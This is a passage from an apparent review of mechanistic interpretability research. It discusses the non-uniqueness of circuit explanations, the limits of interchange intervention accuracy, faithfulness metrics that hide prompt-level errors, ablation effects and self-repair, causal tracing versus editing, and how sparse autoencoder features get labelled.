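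The test then needs two inputs, say 1,1 and 0,1. On 1,1, each of the algorithm's two steps has the value 1, and the answer is 0. Replacing "both" with its value on 0,1, which is 0, changes the algorithm's answer to 1. In the network, the units hold 2 and 1 on 1,1, and the output is 0. Replacing the second unit with its value on 0,1, which is also 0, gives 2 − 0 = 2, which counts as 1, so the network and the algorithm agree.

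There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two steps to replace, which makes 32 interventions of this kind. The network and the algorithm give the same output on all 32, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 1.

The method "a without b, or b without a" cannot reach an IIA of 1 on this network. Suppose the input is 0,0 and the researcher replaces the value of the step "a without b" with its value from another input. The method's answer should become 1 if the new value comes from the input 1,0, and stay 0 if it comes from 0,1. But the hidden units hold the same values on those two inputs, so the network will give the same answer in both cases, however the researcher copies their activations. IIA therefore does pick out one of the two methods in this network.

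### Counting every explanation

A trained network can contain many circuits that each perform its task. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by deleting all the neurons and connections outside it and checking whether the rest still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly.

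Méloux and colleagues then tried to read each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, which requires choosing a cut-off above which an activation counts as true. A neuron with activations of 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four inputs computes "or" if everything above 0 counts as true, and "and" if only 2 does. They kept a reading only if each neuron's value followed from the values given to the neurons that feed into it. An average of 536 readings per circuit passed this check, or about 45,500 in total.

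They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from algorithms. A network of this depth could implement any of 56 formulas for XOR. For just two algorithms, they searched for every alignment with an IIA of 1 and found 159, including some for each. IIA could distinguish two methods in the hand-built network, but not in a trained network with six hidden neurons.

Some of these explanations differ only trivially, because a working circuit with one idle neuron added counts as another circuit. Méloux and colleagues did not count interpretations that only swapped the labels 0 and 1, but they did count circuits that contained one another. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the set to one in their experiments, and they doubt that anyone should dismiss an entirely different explanation for having one extra node.

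When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. This suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause, since a network that has to compute more functions has less room for alternatives. It is hard to say what this implies for language models, which perform far more tasks but also have far more capacity.

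### Aligning any algorithm with any network

In the hand-built network, each step of the algorithm corresponds to a single unit. Language models usually spread information over many neurons, so researchers first convert the activations into new coordinates. They then swap some of these coordinates between two runs and convert the result back. DAS uses a rotation as the conversion, so that each step lies along one or more directions. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the conversion can be any reversible function, however complicated.

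They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network that can do the task. The proof assumes that one could list the possible inputs, as one can with finite texts, and that no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer. Every layer must also have some activations that lead to each possible answer, and the network must have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

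The theorem doesn't apply to the hand-built XOR network, because the network's activations are identical for 0,1 and 1,0. It probably applies to language models, because Sutter and colleagues show that untrained transformers almost certainly give every input different activations, if one ignores rounding, and they cite evidence that trained models come close to doing so.

The theorem holds because the conversion can act as a lookup table. If every input has its own activations, the conversion can identify the input from them and set the new coordinates to the values the algorithm would have for that input. After a swap, the coordinates may form a combination that no input produces. The theorem assumes that some activations lead to the answer the algorithm requires, so the conversion can turn the combination into those. The network's own computation need not resemble the algorithm. Sutter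 and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

A perfect conversion might exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some, using reversible neural networks. They tested a simple algorithm for the IOI task, whose single intermediate step checks whether the giver was named first or second. The IIA was 100% on Pythia language models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm also aligned, somewhat less well, with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learn the task. The 410-million-parameter model begins to master the task around training step 3,000, but the largest conversion scored nearly perfectly at every step from the start.

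A network with random weights has not been trained to track who gave what to whom, so the conversion must have learned the task itself and used the network's activations only as a record of the input. A high IIA with a conversion this powerful gives little information about the network.

### Can restrictions save the test?

The obvious remedy is to allow only linear conversions, such as rotations, as most researchers already do. The theorem does not cover these, and they gave more sensible results on the 410-million-parameter model. Their IIA rose roughly in step with the model's own ability and was nearly perfect only at the end of training.

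Sutter and colleagues think this result intuitively favours linear conversions, but admit they can't justify that formally. Linear conversions sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn some of the task. Allowing only linear conversions can also miss information, since there is evidence that networks store some of it in non-linear ways. In a small network trained to compare two pairs of vectors, linear conversions found the comparisons in the early layers but did much worse in the third, while non-linear ones did nearly perfectly in all three. Either the third layer still held the information in a more complicated form or the non-linear conversion rebuilt it, and IIA cannot distinguish these possibilities.

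The dilemma in the paper's title is that a researcher who allows only linear conversions may miss steps the network takes, but if any conversion is allowed, every algorithm passes. Passing is then not evidence for any of them. Researchers had a similar argument about probes, because a powerful enough probe can learn the task itself. They proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never settled on one. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which conversions to allow.

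Another safeguard is to test the alignment on new data. When Sutter and colleagues trained an alignment on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with none of the same names, the IIA was low, as one would expect from a lookup table. It therefore seems reasonable to require that an alignment work on new names before taking it seriously. But this test would not have helped with XOR, which has only four inputs.

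A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, argues that alignments can identify the wrong cause even without overfitting. Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and computes its output from x₁ alone. Suppose also that the two inputs are equal in every test, either 0,0 or 1,1. An algorithm that computes the output from x₂ will pass as a valid causal abstraction, because swapping in a value of x₂ from another input has the same effect as swapping in x₁. The mistake appears only when someone tests 0,1 and the algorithm gives the wrong output.

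One commenter suggested adding the condition x₁ = x₂ to the explanation, since people may reasonably want one that holds only for typical inputs. The post's author replied that the condition would make the predictions correct but would not make x₂ the cause. That seems right, so an explanation can be wrong about the mechanism even when all its predictions are correct.

Ordinary IOI sentences have the same problem. The repeated name always belongs to the giver, so "avoid the repeated name" and "avoid the giver" predict the same answer on every sentence. The extra sentence about Mary's good day repeats the receiver's name as well, so the two rules no longer match, and GPT-2's mistakes there suggest that it avoids the repeated name. More interventions on the original sentences could not have shown this.

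### Different circuits in language models

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can run a search repeatedly and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the copying task, the model sees five unrelated words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again, after which it should produce the target. An automated search starts with all the connections between attention heads and MLPs and removes each one that barely affects the output.

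Bayat Makou and colleagues drew the words from four bands, from rarer to more common, plus a mixed control. They ran the search three times for each, which made 75 circuits. In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared on average 36.6% of their combined connections, compared with 38.5% for two from the same band. The difference is small but statistically reliable, and someone who compared only the diagrams might conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

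To test that conclusion, they started with the connections shared by the circuits for all five conditions, then added those found in only one. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band they came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions performed practically as well as a full circuit.

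When the search was run three times within a band of the largest model, only about a quarter of the band's connections turned up every time, yet each circuit did about as well on the other searches' test data as on its own. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many circuits that do the same job.

They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or look up the answer in a memorised table, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt. The circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

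Some of the evidence is weaker. When Bayat Makou and colleagues swapped activations between sequences of rare and common words, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time in models above 70 million parameters. But in most models they made the swap close to the last layer, where the activations may already contain the answer. The result would then show that the answers have the same format, but not that the model computes them in the same way. The circuits were also not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from the two more common bands scored only 71.7% on rarer words, while circuits from the rarer bands scored 92.1% on common words. The researchers attribute this to the smaller size of the common-word circuits. They found no such pattern in a second task, choosing between "is" and "are", where circuits again looked different but worked across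 bands.

### Different settings, different circuits

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the researcher's choices instead of the words, with a more worrying result. Someone searching for a circuit must decide how to score connections, what to replace the removed ones with, how to measure success, and how large a circuit to accept. Mahale took the options for seven such choices from published software and ran 15,840 combinations on GPT-2 small and the IOI task. Just under half produced an acceptable circuit.

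The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined connections. Mahale also turned each circuit into a standard statement like those a company might put in the technical documentation that the EU's AI Act requires. About 48% of the statements attributed the behaviour mainly to early layers and 44% to late ones. Two analysts with the same model, task and software could therefore choose different but defensible settings and file contradictory accounts.

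If the circuits were just different samples of one mechanism, as in the copying study, they should behave alike. Mahale tested this by checking whether they got the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of examples, but two circuits that are each right on many examples will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

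That conclusion is stronger than the results support. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and a third of them had only 10. The smallest circuits got about 51% of examples right, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. Two circuits with chance accuracy will get different examples right, but neither explains how GPT-2 does the task. Larger circuits reached accuracies of up to 95%, and two circuits with that accuracy would agree on about 90% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. Their low kappa shows that they make different mistakes, but it is little evidence of how they produce the answers they both get right.

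The same arithmetic weakens one piece of evidence for a common mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, in the models above 70 million parameters, pairs of copying circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. Those circuits were right 88% to 96% of the time on average, so they would agree on 79% to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. By this measure, the copying circuits may be no more alike than Mahale's. The case for a common mechanism therefore depends on the connections that help across bands, which Mahale did not test for.

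Much of the conflict comes from the studies' designs. Bayat Makou and colleagues fixed one set of search settings per model, and in models above 70 million parameters, all their circuits kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Mahale let the settings vary, and many of the resulting circuits could hardly do the task. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the share of pairs with different statements fell from 73% to 27%. Copying is also a simpler task than IOI, and the heads at the core of the copying study's circuits were largely the ones earlier researchers had found. Neither study tested a model above 1.4 billion parameters.

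### Twelve neurons and 4,096 subsets

When the interpretability company Goodfire removed 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B, the language model changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary, and whether a different group would work as well. A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all.

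In one experiment, the model Qwen3-0.6B answered ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected the 12 neurons whose removal hurt the answers most. Setting them to zero reduced the logit difference between the two options by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 selected neurons reduced the difference by 24% on ten new questions.

When Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the margin barely moved. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically varying by about 0.12 around values of about 2.5. The answer depends on this steady signal, which zeroing removes, but Yavuz found no sign that it contains information about particular capitals, such as Paris or Stockholm. The group had passed the usual comparison with random neurons and carried over to new questions, so neither check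 is enough to show what a group of neurons represents.

Yavuz then tested two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer, a model has to get from the film to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is. The models were Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, and each was tested only on the 10 or 11 of the 20 questions it could already answer. Overwriting the selected neurons made the intermediate answer ("Simba") more likely than the final one ("Scar") in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting random neurons never did.

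Reversing a model's preference rarely required all 12 neurons. For the Lion King question, the smallest group that reversed the preference had four neurons in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama, and for some other questions a single neuron was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference. Yavuz did not establish that two such groups could each change whether a model writes "Scar" or "Simba". Four different groups of four neurons made Qwen write "Simba", but all four groups included the same two neurons.

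Separate groups were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose that dividing line after seeing some of the data and treats the pattern as exploratory. A simple explanation is that reversing a smaller margin takes fewer neurons, so more groups can do it without overlapping. If the margin is 2.5 and each of the 12 neurons reduces it by 1, any three will reverse the preference. That gives 220 possible trios, and many pairs of them have no neuron in common. With a margin of 6.5, it takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven out of 12 must overlap.

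The measured effects were roughly additive. Adding up the effects of single neurons and scaling the total down slightly accounted for 84% to 90% of the variation among the subsets in a typical case. So the many alternative groups need not be rival mechanisms. A list of 12 numbers, one per neuron, roughly predicts which groups will work and is a better explanation than any one group.

Yavuz's experiments leave many questions unanswered. Yavuz drew all the subsets from 12 preselected neurons, so the experiments can't show what the rest of the model could do instead, and intervened only on the last token of the prompt. Patching in activations from an unrelated two-step question also typically reduced the margin by about 85% to 92%, so part of the effect comes from disrupting "Scar" rather than supplying "Simba". The largest model Yavuz tested has about a twentieth as many parameters as the one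 Goodfire used, and none of the experiments tested Goodfire's 18 neurons.

### When are two explanations the same?

If explanations that look different can be equivalent, a definition of equivalence would help. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. By this standard, the two methods for XOR are different, because the hand-built network fits "a or b, but not both" and cannot fit "a without b, or b without a".

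Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva use an approximation. They make variants of each model by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the mechanism unchanged. They then measure how well a linear formula converts one model's activations into another's. If a model's own variants are no closer to it than the other model is, the two models probably use the same algorithm. Their score is near 1 in that case and near 0 if the models are easy to tell apart.

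They first tried this on transformers that they had programmed by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Different sorting programs had an average score of 0.43 with each other, but sorting programs scored only 0.01 with counting programs. On the IOI task, GPT-2 models scored 0.73 with each other, Pythia models scored 0.92 with each other, and the score between the two families was 0.13. This fits earlier work that found different circuits in the two families.

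The method has the same weakness as IIA. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that if one allows every alignment, any network fits any explanation, and all explanations for a task become equivalent. They avoid this by choosing a linear comparison, but a different choice could give a different result. They also need to know beforehand which parts of a model lie outside its circuit.

The method does not require researchers to specify the algorithm. Sun and Toneva see this as an advantage, because researchers could establish that a large model works like a small one and then study only the small one. This would be useful if the small model's mechanism were easier to understand. If it is also opaque, researchers will know that the two models work the same way but will not understand how either works.

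### Does it matter for understanding?

Having several valid explanations is often harmless. A computer chip, for example, can be described in terms of registers or logic gates. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases by looking for explanations that compete at the same level of detail. But even competing explanations need not be a problem. Méloux and colleagues give the example of classical mechanics, which has a Lagrangian and a Hamiltonian formulation. The two use different basic quantities but make identical predictions, and few people would say that physicists who know both understand motion less than those who know only one.

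Some researchers would go further and ask only that an explanation let people predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues attribute this view in part to the defenders of DAS in the dispute over hidden pathways. On this view, people need not choose between two explanations that both work. But they can only verify that an explanation works on the inputs and interventions they have tried. For example, the explanation "avoid the giver" worked perfectly until someone tried a prompt that mentioned Mary an extra time.

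A trained network may also actually perform the same task in two ways. Language models contain backup components, and a network that aligns perfectly with two algorithms may be running both. The complete explanation would then include both, and someone who found only one would wrongly expect that disabling it would stop the behaviour. Bayat Makou and colleagues consider this possible for their copying circuits, but their experiments could not confirm it.

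People who understand two rival explanations can work out where they disagree and test that case. For example, anyone who understands "avoid the repeated name" and "avoid the giver" can see that the two rules would give different answers if a sentence repeated a name other than the giver's. With two opaque circuits of 4,000 connections each, researchers could run both on many inputs and hope to find a disagreement. If they found one, they would know which circuit had predicted the network's answer, but probably not why the other had failed or where else the better one might go wrong.

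## Does a circuit that passes its tests explain a particular answer?

A circuit's score on a faithfulness test is an average over many prompts, so a circuit can match the model on average without matching it on a particular prompt. Most researchers would prefer the higher-scoring of two circuits for the same behaviour, but that circuit may not explain why GPT-2 wrote the wrong name in one sentence.

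### How the score works

To compute the usual score, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and measure the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus that of its strongest rival. They average the margin over many prompts and rescale it so that the intact model scores 1 and the fully ablated model scores 0:

faithfulness = (circuit's average − ablated model's average) / (full model's average − ablated model's average)

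Wang and colleagues calculated the 87% they reported for the 2022 IOI circuit with a simpler version of the formula, which does not subtract the ablated model's average. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) pairs the full formula with a test of completeness, which ablates the circuit rather than the rest of the model and checks that the score falls to about 0.

Some invented margins for four IOI prompts show what an average can hide:

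| Prompt | Full model | Everything ablated | Circuit alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Faithfulness is (4 − 1) / (4 − 1) = 1, a perfect score, even though the circuit is 3 points off on every prompt and gives the right name on the fourth, where the model gives the wrong one. Averages can also mislead about steering, since the average response can rise smoothly with steering strength while the responses to many prompts move in the opposite direction.

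How well a real circuit reproduces the model's behaviour also varies widely from prompt to prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, calculated the share of GPT-2's margin that the 2022 circuit recovered on each IOI prompt. On a few prompts the share was tens of thousands of per cent, which can happen when the model is nearly undecided. If the model's margin is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit has "recovered" 20,000%. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

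*Sparse Transformer* (2026) explains that a score above 1 means the parts outside the circuit work against the answer on balance. Leaving them out makes the circuit more decisive than the model, but that does not make the score better than perfect.

### The answers a model gets wrong

Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, scored circuits separately on the prompts a model gets right and the ones it gets wrong. To agree with the model on an error, a circuit has to give the same wrong answer. GPT-2 small got 884 of their 100,000 IOI prompts wrong. They compared its choices with those of the 2022 circuit and of circuits from three automated search methods, using mean ablation:

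| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Agreement where GPT-2 is right | Agreement where GPT-2 is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 circuit | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Overall agreement would have hidden the problem because GPT-2 makes so few errors. A program that always returned the right name would agree with GPT-2 on 99.1% of these prompts, however it worked inside.

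All three search methods compared the circuit's output probabilities with the model's, on errors as well as right answers. To test whether the searches had seen too few errors, Zhang and colleagues ran a separate experiment with ACDC that gave errors half of the total weight. The circuit's agreement with the model rose from 9.3% to 37.0% on errors but fell from 98.7% to 91.0% on right answers. At GPT-2's error rate, that means matching the model on about 245 more wrong answers per 100,000 prompts and about 7,600 fewer right ones.

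Errors are much more common in the docstring task, in which a four-layer transformer reads a Python function with a half-finished description and has to pick the next argument from 14 candidates. The model fails on 35% of the prompts. Under mean ablation, a circuit that researchers had earlier found by hand has a faithfulness of 1.017, but it reproduces 77.1% of the model's right answers and only 35.8% of its wrong ones. An EAP-IG circuit with 500 connections has a faithfulness of 0.651, the lowest of the twelve results for this task, so anyone choosing by faithfulness would reject it. Yet it reproduces 69.4% of the wrong answers, more than any other circuit, and 65.6% of the right ones.

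Zhang and colleagues also used science questions and subtraction problems from MIB, a public benchmark for interpretability methods. Gemma-2 2B gave wrong answers to 38% of the harder science questions used in the search, so the search included many errors. Even so, a circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of the model's right answers on the test questions and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

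Models often give wrong answers by a narrow margin, though, and a small disturbance can flip any such answer, right or wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired each error with a right answer that the model had given by almost the same margin. This removed some of the gaps. On the harder science questions, a circuit with 2% of Llama-3.1 8B's connections reproduced 80.0% of all right answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, less than the 54.9% of errors it reproduced. On the easier questions, Gemma's circuits still had gaps of 15 to 21 points at three sizes. On IOI, closeness explains very little of the gap, since the 2022 circuit reproduced 94.9% of the close right answers and 14.8% of the wrong ones.

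### Why GPT-2 wrote "Courtney"

To find out what the 2022 circuit was missing, Zhang and colleagues searched 3,574 possible additions, each an attention head at a particular place in the sentence, and kept 63. They tested the larger circuit on 26,000 further prompts, 225 of which GPT-2 gets wrong. The circuit's agreement with GPT-2 rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on those errors and fell from 99.3% to 98.9% on right answers. It therefore matched GPT-2 on 137 more errors and 106 fewer right answers than the 2022 circuit did.

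Random additions of the same kind reached between 17% and 41% on errors, so including more of the model helps somewhat whichever parts are added. The researchers also tried shifting the original circuit's output towards the repeated name by a fixed amount, with the same loss in right answers. That reached only 20.4%, which suggests that the added heads do more than lower the circuit's confidence.

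One of the errors occurs in "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The answer should be "Sara", which the 2022 circuit gives, but GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to "Courtney". The added heads carry information from the position of the object, "bone", and this changes the input to the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name. Because the S-inhibition heads' output changes, the name movers attend more to "Courtney" and copy it.

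To check this route, Zhang and colleagues took the changed part of the S-inhibition signal and fed it to the name movers of the original circuit, leaving everything else alone. The circuit then made GPT-2's mistake on 120 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. They also replaced the information coming from the object with what it would have been if the object were a snack, which restored the right name on 107 of the 137. When they repeated the replacement with the S-inhibition heads' output held fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, which means that much of the object's influence passes through these heads. The experiment does not show which properties of a bone matter.

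A separate route starts with five heads in the first layer. They change how the model represents the right name, and the name movers then retrieve it less strongly. Patching in this change alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors.

### Scores depend on the ablation

The 2022 team tested their circuit by replacing the outputs of whole heads with averages, at specified positions in the sentence. Miller and colleagues varied the test on the same circuit. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, the median score rose well above 100%. It fell when they used activations from another prompt instead of averages, and again when they ablated at every position. The score also depended on the number of prompts in the average.

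This happens partly because the type of ablation determines what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this on a tiny transformer compiled from a written program, so its algorithm is known exactly. The transformer computes what fraction of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection seems unnecessary. Setting the activation to zero destroys the position information, and the program fails. The correct circuit therefore depends on the test. On IOI, a circuit tested with zero ablation must include whatever makes GPT-2 predict a name at all, while a circuit tested with mean ablation need not.

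The choice of ablation can move faithfulness and agreement on errors in opposite directions. When Zhang and colleagues switched from average activations to activations from other prompts, the faithfulness of the 2022 circuit dropped from 0.956 to 0.644, but its agreement on errors rose from 15.2% to 40.6%. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scores each circuit in six ways because changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of search methods. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. Gao and colleagues found that even one of its conditions was much harder for their sparse circuits to meet than the mean-ablation test.

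An ablation may not even remove the information it targets. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, consider neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true. Suppose that a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one. The midpoint, 2, carries no information about which statement it was. They measure every intervention against that midpoint, in a quantity equivalent to

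dose = (new value − midpoint) / (original value − midpoint)

Leaving the neuron alone is a dose of 1, setting it to the midpoint is a dose of 0, and giving it the other statement's value is a dose of −1. For the true statement, zero ablation is a dose of (0 − 2) / (3 − 2) = −2, which pushes the neuron past its value for the false statement. For the false statement, the dose is (0 − 2) / (1 − 2) = 2, so the ablation doubles the signal the researcher meant to delete.

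### When later layers compensate

GPT-2's backup name movers are one example of a wider pattern, in which later parts of a model make up for what an ablation removes. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model as it completed 1,209 factual prompts. After they ablated an attention layer, a later one often contributed more to the answer than before. Late MLPs, which normally reduce the leading answer's logit, also reduced it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. An ablation test would therefore suggest that a layer that had added 10 points to the logit added only about 3.

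Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found such compensation in several model families. Its size varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the original effect, so no fixed factor can correct for it. The compensation also makes the two standard tests of a circuit disagree. For some prompts in *Sparse Transformer*, a small circuit reproduces the prediction by itself, yet ablating that circuit leaves much of the answer's probability intact.

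In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the compensating parts directly. On the IOI task, ablating the three main name movers and the eight known backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects. To find backups in general, they measured the effect of ablating each head before and after removing the main heads, and looked for the largest increases. This identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model.

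Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail, but Ahmad and colleagues think the intact model already compensates. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons that supply more than half of the model's true-or-false verdict. They varied the strength of their intervention on these neurons in steps and recorded what later components contributed. For 68 of the 81 components, the contribution changed roughly linearly, and 52 of those 68 moved in the opposite direction to the main neurons. On this account, a component that always pushes against the verdict pushes less as the main signal weakens, which looks like a repair under ablation. Seven of the ten IOI heads they could test in GPT-2 small behaved the same way.

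The straight line is good evidence for the true-or-false task, the only task studied in detail. Gong and colleagues' method cannot distinguish between the two accounts because it compares only two states, with the main heads present or absent. A head that switches on and a head that responds gradually could produce the same result.

### Finding a fact and changing it

A more practical test of a causal finding is whether people can use it to decide where to intervene. Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, locates facts by adding noise to the name of the subject, such as "Paris", and restoring clean activations one place at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. Its results guided ROME, which rewrites a fact by editing the weights of one MLP layer.

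*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

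Hase and colleagues found that ROME scored above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation in its scores for tracing to predict. But they also tried other edits and editing methods, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, where the choice of layer explained much less of the variation in success. Tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points to the share explained. They suggest that tracing shows where information about a fact passes through the network, while editing success shows where one can override it.

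In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied 16 of a 7-billion-parameter model's 1,024 attention heads, which a probe had picked out as representing truthfulness. With a standard steering method, changing these heads made the model more truthful, and changing random heads did much less. When the researchers instead searched for the best possible edit to each set of heads, 16 random heads worked as well as the chosen ones. The first comparison had favoured the chosen heads because the steering method suited them. The researchers also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these edits worked about as well as retraining the output weights throughout the model's attention layers.

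In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), causal tracing places the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found that the best layers to edit partly overlapped with those identified by tracing, so they chose layers by trying the edits.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) report a partial exception in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They too found that choosing which components to edit by tracing their effects on the output was often no better than updating the whole model. They also identified the MLP layers that look up facts about a subject, such as which sport an athlete plays, before later parts of the model turn the fact into an answer. Edits to those layers held up better when the researchers asked about the fact in a multiple-choice format or retrained the model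 on some of the original facts. In this case, knowing what the components do was more useful than measuring how much they affect the output.

### Was the circuit only ever an account of the task?

Someone could defend the 2022 circuit by saying that Wang and colleagues set out to explain how GPT-2 identifies the right name, not why it sometimes fails. Similarly, long division explains how a pupil gets sums right without having to explain the pupil's slips. Miller and colleagues give this defence some support, since in their view a circuit is an account of whatever task the prompts and the ablation define. The "Courtney" error also gives it some support, because the name movers and S-inhibition heads did the jobs that the 2022 description gives them, although they used an input that the circuit leaves out.

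On this defence, the circuit does not explain every answer, and it may not fully explain the right ones either. Long division explains a pupil's right answers only if the pupil is using long division, and slips are often the best evidence of the method. The program that always returns the right name would do well on any test limited to prompts that GPT-2 gets right. The object of the sentence probably also affects GPT-2's output on many of those prompts, but not enough to change the name. In those cases, the circuit gives the right name but leaves out part of what raised or lowered the probability GPT-2 gave it.

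Reproducing a model's errors is not enough to explain its answers either, as Zhang and colleagues say. On the harder science questions, they fitted a correction to the output of a Qwen circuit, which raised the circuit's agreement with Qwen on errors from 38.5% to 62.8%. The correction added no components to the circuit and did not explain how Qwen goes wrong.

This defence is not available for an opaque circuit. People can defend the 2022 circuit with an account of the task because they can state one in a sentence. If nobody can say what 4,000 connections do, they have only the score. Adding connections until the circuit also reproduced the errors would improve that score, but nobody would learn anything about the bone.

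## Do the descriptions given to features and components say what they do?

Most people learn about a causal finding through a label, such as "this feature is about royalty". A diagram of 50 boxes looks much more like an explanation when the boxes have names instead of numbers, but if the names are wrong, the reader gets a clear but false account of what the network does. A label can describe the text that activates a feature, the feature's effect on the output, or both, and researchers often have evidence only about the text.

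### From examples to a sentence

The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of few features from a large dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Each SAE rewrites a list of 2,304 activations, x, as

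x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z₇₃₇₂₈d₇₃₇₂₈

Each d is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and each z is how active that feature is on the current token. Training keeps nearly all the z's at zero, so in a typical setting only about 160 of the 73,728 features are active at once. Training doesn't label the features, so someone has to name them afterwards.

Researchers label a feature by running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages on which the feature is most active and looking for what they have in common. There are too many features for people to do this by hand, so a language model usually writes the label. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, for example, the researchers told the language model to "focus on the common pattern across all examples" and to say when the pattern was unclear. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*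 (2024), labels written by large models scored about as well as labels written by a human.

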